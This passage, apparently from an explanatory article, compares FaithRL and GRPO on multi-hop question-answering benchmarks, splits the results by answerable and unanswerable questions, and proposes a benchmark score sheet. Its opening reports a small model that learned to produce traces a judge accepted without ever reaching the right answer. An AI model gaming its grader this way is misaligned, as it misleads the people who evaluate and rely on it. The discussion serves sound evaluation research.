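The 0.5B model learned to write traces that the judge accepted, but it never reached the exact answer. The 3B model became much more accurate, but nearly all its traces failed. Averaging the two scores would give about 42 for the 0.5B model on HotpotQA and 30 for the 3B model, which would favour the model that got every answer wrong.

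Gui and colleagues found a different trade-off. Their method rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and checks each reasoning step against the evidence. A supported answer gets full credit. In the strictest version, unsupported steps earn nothing even if they lead to the right answer, and supported steps aren't penalized even if the answer is wrong. This is similar to giving credit only when both the answer and the reasoning are right, but it doesn't penalize a model for the part it got right.

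They compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which in their baseline rewards only correct responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of correct responses was almost the same (82.4% against 82.8%), and wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 7.3%. The share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training but did not improve meaningfully with GRPO.

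The averages conceal a loss, because half the test questions lacked a necessary document. Separating the two halves gives these results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Method | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GRPO | 86.8 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 81.6 |
| HotpotQA | FaithRL | 79.8 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 92.4 |
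| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GRPO | 82.0 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 87.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | FaithRL | 78.0 | 8.6 | 13.4 | 92.7 |
| MuSiQue | GRPO | 65.9 | 23.5 | 10.6 | 92.9 |
| MuSiQue | FaithRL | 54.2 | 9.1 | 36.7 | 97.2 |

FaithRL answers fewer answerable questions correctly than GRPO on every benchmark but makes up for it by declining more of the unanswerable ones. Which method scores higher overall therefore depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If only one in ten were unanswerable, the same results would give GRPO about 79% correct responses and FaithRL about 73%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on answerable questions was smaller, between 1.8 and 4.2 points, and the average over the answerable and unanswerable halves rose.

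This is mainly a trade-off between answering and declining. Some of the correct answers that FaithRL lost may have been lucky guesses, which a user who wants supported answers would not miss, but others may have been well supported. A four-way table for the answerable questions would show how many of each there were.

How developers combine rewards also affects accuracy. Adding only the step check to GRPO lowered the average share of correct responses from 82.8% to 77.8%, and adding only the new outcome reward lowered it to 79.8%. Adding both lowered it by just 0.4 points. Rewarding better-supported reasoning can therefore reduce accuracy, and developers can see the reduction only if they score accuracy and reasoning separately.

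### A short score sheet

A benchmark could publish a sheet like this for every system, with margins of error. Joint F1 can stay on it for comparison with older results.

| Line | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer exact match and F1 | How closely the answer matches the gold answer |
| Support precision and recall | How closely the cited facts match the gold annotations |
| Four-way table | How often right and wrong answers come with cited facts that establish them |
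| Answers changed after removing cited facts, and after removing uncited facts | How much the answer depends on the facts the system cites |
| Answerable questions declined, and unanswerable questions answered | Whether the system recognizes when its evidence is incomplete |
| Number of sentences cited | How much a reader has to check, and whether the system gains by citing everything |
| Right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted by people | Whether the explanation helps people decide when to trust the answer |
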